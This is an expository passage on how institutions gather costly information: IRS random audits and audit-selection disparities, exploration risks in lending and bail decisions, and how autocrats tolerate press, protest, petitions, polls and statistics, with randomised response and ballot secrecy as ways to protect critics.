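The United States has explored in this way for decades to find out who underpays tax. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) learns what a taxpayer really owed only if it audits the return, so its ordinary audits have selective labels. It therefore also audits a random sample through its National Research Program. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the IRS did about 13,500 to 15,500 of these research audits a year between 2010 and 2014, and that they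 made up about 2% of audits for the 2014 tax year. Auditors check nearly every line of the return. Some types of return are more likely to be selected than others, but the IRS sets those chances, so analysts can correct for them by weighting.

Elzayn and colleagues used the random audits to study how the IRS chooses taxpayers for ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from taxpayers' names and neighbourhoods, which gave a range rather than a single figure. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the gap came from people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and middle incomes. Among them, Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to be audited.

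The ordinary audits could not show whether Black claimants were underpaying more, because nobody knew what the unaudited claimants owed. The researchers therefore used 71,878 random audits. In one test, they selected returns as if the IRS already knew the result of each audit. They chose Black claimants less often than other claimants when looking for the most unpaid tax of any kind, but more often when looking for the most overclaimed credits. The IRS has said that its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits.

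Two hypothetical taxpayers show why an audit rule's goal matters. One hides business income, underpaying his tax by $9,000 and collecting $3,000 in credits he isn't owed. The other wrongly claims $4,000 in credits for a nephew who lived with her for only five months of the year. A rule that targets overclaimed credits picks the second taxpayer, although the first cost the government three times as much. Elzayn and colleagues found that the claimants who underreported most tended to resemble the first taxpayer and were disproportionately not Black.

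Ordinary audits might never have exposed this. Most audits of these claimants are done by post and cover a few issues, so an auditor who asks where a claimant's nephew lived may never examine the claimant's business income. If the IRS trained a model on those audits alone, it would learn only about the offences its auditors had looked for. A full check of randomly chosen returns also reveals offences they hadn't looked for. The researchers estimate that pursuing all unpaid tax would find more of it, though each audit would cost more.

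The random audit programme probably still runs, but the IRS has fewer people to run it. In April 2026, Holtzblatt (2026) told Congress in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026* that new tax gap studies, which draw on the random audits, would take years to appear, but she did not suggest that they had ended. Elzayn and colleagues note that federal law effectively requires a minimum number of research audits of Earned Income Tax Credit returns. But 19% of IRS staff had left by October 2025, and a former IRS official mentioned research staff among the experts who had gone, in a discussion published by Brookings (2026).

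According to The Accountant, the IRS began 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal year 2025 than in the year before. Journal of Accountancy reports that revenue from audits fell by 35%. These figures do not separate random audits from ordinary ones. Still, an agency short of auditors and revenue has a reason to cut audits it does not expect to pay for themselves.

Random audits are also slow. A new deduction for overtime pay began with the 2025 tax year, and 25 million filers had claimed it by 14 April 2026, far more than the Tax Policy Center estimated would benefit. The gap suggests widespread error. Holtzblatt expects no reliable figures on these errors before the deduction expires at the end of 2028.

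The IRS can check wages more quickly, without audits, because employers report what they pay. Holtzblatt says that taxpayers report 99% of wages accurately. For 2025, Congress waived the requirement that employers report overtime separately, so the IRS lacks the usual independent record of overtime for that year.

### Who bears the risk?

The decision-maker benefits from exploration, but much of the harm falls on other people. If half of the lender's 50 random borrowers default, the lender loses 1,500 on those loans, and 25 people are left with a debt they couldn't pay and perhaps a damaged credit record. Unlike those borrowers, who asked for a loan, taxpayers don't ask to be audited. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes refunds during an audit, which is hardest on people with low incomes. An audit can also deter people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. The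 National Taxpayer Advocate, who represents taxpayers within the IRS, has urged Congress to compensate people whose random audit finds nothing wrong.

A court could learn more by releasing some defendants whom it would normally jail, but part of the risk would fall on strangers, whom those defendants might attack. Jailing people at random would be unjust, and it would also be useless for learning, because the court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Where random release is unacceptable, comparing strict and lenient judges gives some of the same information without adding any risk.

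Medical trials normally require patients' consent, and most doctors think a trial is ethical only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better. In lending, the uncertainty condition would allow random approvals just below the cut-off, where the lender can't be sure that refusal is right, but not where default is almost certain. This limits the harm, but the lender learns nothing about the people furthest from those it already accepts. If it has wrongly judged a whole ethnic group almost certain to default, the condition would stop it from making the loans that could reveal the mistake.

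A lender could also reduce the harm by offering refused applicants 200 dollars instead of 5,000. But people who can repay 200 dollars may not be able to repay 5,000, so the lender would learn less about whether to make the larger loan.

### What rulers let themselves hear

Some rulers also pay for information, by tolerating speech that they could suppress.

| Channel | What it reveals | Who learns it | Risk to the ruler |
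|---|---|---|---|
| Partly free press | Officials' failures and corruption | The ruler and the public | Readers may blame him and organise |
| Tolerated local protest | Which groups are angry enough to take a risk | The ruler and bystanders | The protest may spread |
| Petitions | Particular grievances, with names and places | Officials, and the ruler if they pass them on | Small, unless petitioners join forces |
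| Confidential polls | How common an opinion is | The ruler and the pollsters | The results may leak |
| Secret ballots | How many people support each side, and where | Everyone, if the count is honest | He may lose office |
| Independent statistics | Harvests, prices and deaths | Everyone, if he publishes them | They may contradict his claims |

*Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009), by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, models a dictator who needs free media to learn which bureaucrats are failing, but the same reports help citizens to act against him. In the model, he needs competent bureaucrats less if his money comes from oil.

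Suppose, with invented figures, that a ruler who censors the press collects 50 in taxes and has a 95% chance of keeping power. A free press would increase tax revenue to 60 by exposing bad officials, but reduce his chance of keeping power to 90%. Without oil, his expected revenue is 47.5 if he censors and 54 if he doesn't, so he allows a free press. With oil revenue of 200, his expected revenue is 237.5 if he censors and 234 if he doesn't, so he censors.

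Egorov, Guriev and Sonin compared countries over time and found that media were less free where there was more oil, especially in nondemocratic countries. This fits their theory, but a ruler with oil money can also afford more police and buy newspapers, which would produce the same pattern.

A ruler can learn from protests which groups are close to revolt. Peter Lorentzen's *Regularizing Rioting* (2013) uses a formal model and the case of China to argue that a government can gain from tolerating, and even encouraging, small protests over narrow economic complaints. For example, some factories might owe their workers a week's pay and others a year's, and only the workers owed a year's pay might eventually revolt. If protest were safe, both groups would march, and if the police shot protesters, neither would, so in both cases the government couldn't tell the groups apart. But if protesters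 risk a night in jail, only the workers owed a year's pay will think marching is worth the risk, and the government can make sure they get their money.

In Lorentzen's analysis, protests should be most common where discontent is moderate, so a rise in protest doesn't necessarily mean a government is weakening. A fall is equally hard to interpret. *A Protest Society Evaluated* (2020) collected more than 12,000 news stories about mass protests in China from 2000 to 2019 and found that protests subsided after the mid-2010s. People may have had fewer grievances, or the government may have become less tolerant of protest or of news about it. In June 2016, police detained Lu Yuyu, a blogger who published a daily count of protests, and a court later sentenced him to four years in prison.

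A government can also make organisers apply for permission, which tells it who wants to protest and about what before anyone marches. In a study of protests in Russia, Tertytchnaya found that protesters were less able to win public support when the authorities had refused them a permit. By refusing a permit, a government can therefore reduce the risk it faces from a protest and still keep the information in the application. But organisers who expect a refusal may stop applying.

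Petitions contain more detail than a march, but they have to pass through officials. Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu (2016) sent online requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third responded, and considerably more did when the message threatened a protest or a complaint to higher authorities. The threat worked because petitions could harm an official's career, but that also gave officials a reason to stop people from petitioning. Human Rights Watch reported in 2009 that local officials had petitioners in Beijing seized and held in secret "black jails". Like the city system that made its complaint form longer, they were reducing complaints without dealing with the grievances.

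A government can poll people confidentially, bypassing local officials and keeping the results from the public. In East Germany, the Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig surveyed young people anonymously. It found that the share of apprentices who identified strongly with the state fell from about half in 1985 to less than a fifth in October 1988, a year before the Berlin Wall opened. Public displays of loyalty had concealed this decline. The leadership did not act on the findings, and it had already closed the party's own polling institute in 1979.

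A secret ballot gives a ruler better information than a poll, but it gives everyone else the same information. Poland's communist government allowed partly free elections in June 1989 and reserved most seats in the lower house for itself and its allies. The opposition movement Solidarity won all 161 lower-house seats it could contest and 99 of the 100 Senate seats. Poland had a non-communist prime minister by the end of August.

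Independent statistics can embarrass a ruler even if no citizen expresses an opinion. The Soviet census of 1937 counted about 162 million people, several million fewer than the government expected, partly because of the famine earlier in the decade. Stalin suppressed the results and had leading census officials arrested, some of whom were shot. The officials who ran the next census, in 1939, knew this and reported 170 million.

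Outsiders can sometimes detect such distortion with a record that the government doesn't control. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official economic growth with the growth of night-time lights seen from satellites. He estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% would be reported as about 2.7%. A ruler could use the same comparison to learn that some of his officials had exaggerated, but not which ones.

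Governments may also stop collecting a figure without suppressing anyone. Holtzblatt reports that the IRS has dropped its measure of taxpayer satisfaction, explaining only that an agreement between agencies ended in 2025. She thinks the old score was too broad to identify particular weaknesses and suggests detailed surveys of taxpayers' experiences instead.

### Why people doubt a promise not to punish them

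Most of these channels work only if people believe they can speak safely. A ruler may sincerely promise not to punish his critics, because he wants the information. But once they have spoken, he knows who they are, and punishing them may seem more useful to him than keeping his word. Economists call this a *commitment problem*. Citizens can foresee this, so they may stay silent even if the promise is sincere.

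Even a slight doubt that they are safe from punishment may stop people from complaining. Suppose a resident values the dismissal of a corrupt tax collector at 10 and thinks a complaint has a 30% chance of achieving it, so complaining is worth 3 to him. If he values avoiding prison at 1,000, he will complain only if he thinks the chance of prison is below 0.3%. A promise not to imprison him that he considers 99% reliable still leaves a 1% chance, which is too high for him to complain.

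Mao encouraged Chinese intellectuals to criticise the party in the Hundred Flowers Campaign. In 1957, after several weeks of harsher criticism than he seems to have expected, he launched the Anti-Rightist Campaign against the critics. Historians disagree about whether he had planned a trap or changed his mind, but either way people learned that they could be punished for accepting an invitation to speak. Local officials had that lesson to remember when the harvest fell short two years later.

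A ruler can rebuild trust by leaving critics alone for a long time, but each year of restraint is only weak evidence about what he will do when he feels threatened. He may also expose an informant by acting on what the informant told him. If only one clerk knew about a bribe, everyone can work out who reported it once the person who took it is arrested.

### Courts, elections and anonymity

A promise is more believable if somebody else can enforce it. In *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (2007), Tamir Moustafa argues that Egypt's government set up the Supreme Constitutional Court in 1979 largely to convince investors that it would not seize their property. The court was convincing because it could rule against the government. It later protected opposition parties too, and its rulings on election law twice led to the dissolution of parliament. In the early 2000s the government brought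 the court under control by appointing new judges. A court powerful enough to reassure critics also threatens the ruler, who may weaken it when critics need it most.

Elections protect critics less directly, by giving voters a chance to remove a leader who abuses critics. They also make information more useful, because voters can act on it. In 2003, Brazil's federal government began to choose municipalities by lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2008) compared towns with similar levels of corruption whose audits came out before or after the 2004 mayoral elections. Corrupt mayors did worse where the findings came out before the vote, especially in towns with a local radio station. The auditors found the corruption in the accounts, so nobody in those towns had to risk speaking. The study therefore shows that voters use such evidence, but not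 that elections make it safe to provide.

Anonymity protects critics even from a ruler who wants to punish them, because he can't identify them. Before Chile introduced an effective secret ballot in 1958, landlords could find out how their workers voted. Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson (2008) found that after the reform, the vote for right-wing parties, which landlords favoured, fell most in areas with many tenant labourers. The earlier results had partly reflected the landlords' preferences.

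People also have to believe that the ballot is secret. Before the 2010 election, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2013) sent registered American voters letters explaining how ballot secrecy is protected. Among people with no record of voting before, turnout rose by more than three percentage points, or about a fifth. The letters didn't make the ballot any more secret, so some of these people had apparently been staying at home because they doubted its secrecy.

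*Randomised response*, which Stanley Warner invented in 1965, uses chance to protect people who answer sensitive questions. In a common version, each person tosses a coin that the interviewer can't see, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that a person's true answer is "yes". If 65% of people say "yes", about 50% did so because of the coin and the other 15% were answering truthfully. Since only about half of the people were asked to answer truthfully, about 30% of the population would truthfully say "yes". Like the officer who knows how many days he spent in each district, the researcher can correct for the distortion because he knows the odds of the coin toss.

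Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) tested randomised response and other indirect methods, including list experiments, on a 2011 vote in Mississippi over an anti-abortion measure. They asked people how they had voted and compared the answers with the official result. Direct questions seriously underestimated the vote against the measure. The indirect methods came much closer, and randomised response was among the most accurate. The respondents risked only their neighbours' disapproval, so people who fear the police might trust the coin less.

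All these forms of anonymity work by reducing what a person says to a vote or a number. The governor might learn from a randomised survey that 30% of residents have paid a bribe, but not who took the bribes. A resident who wants his well repaired has to say which well is dry, and if only three families use it, the governor will have a good idea who complained.
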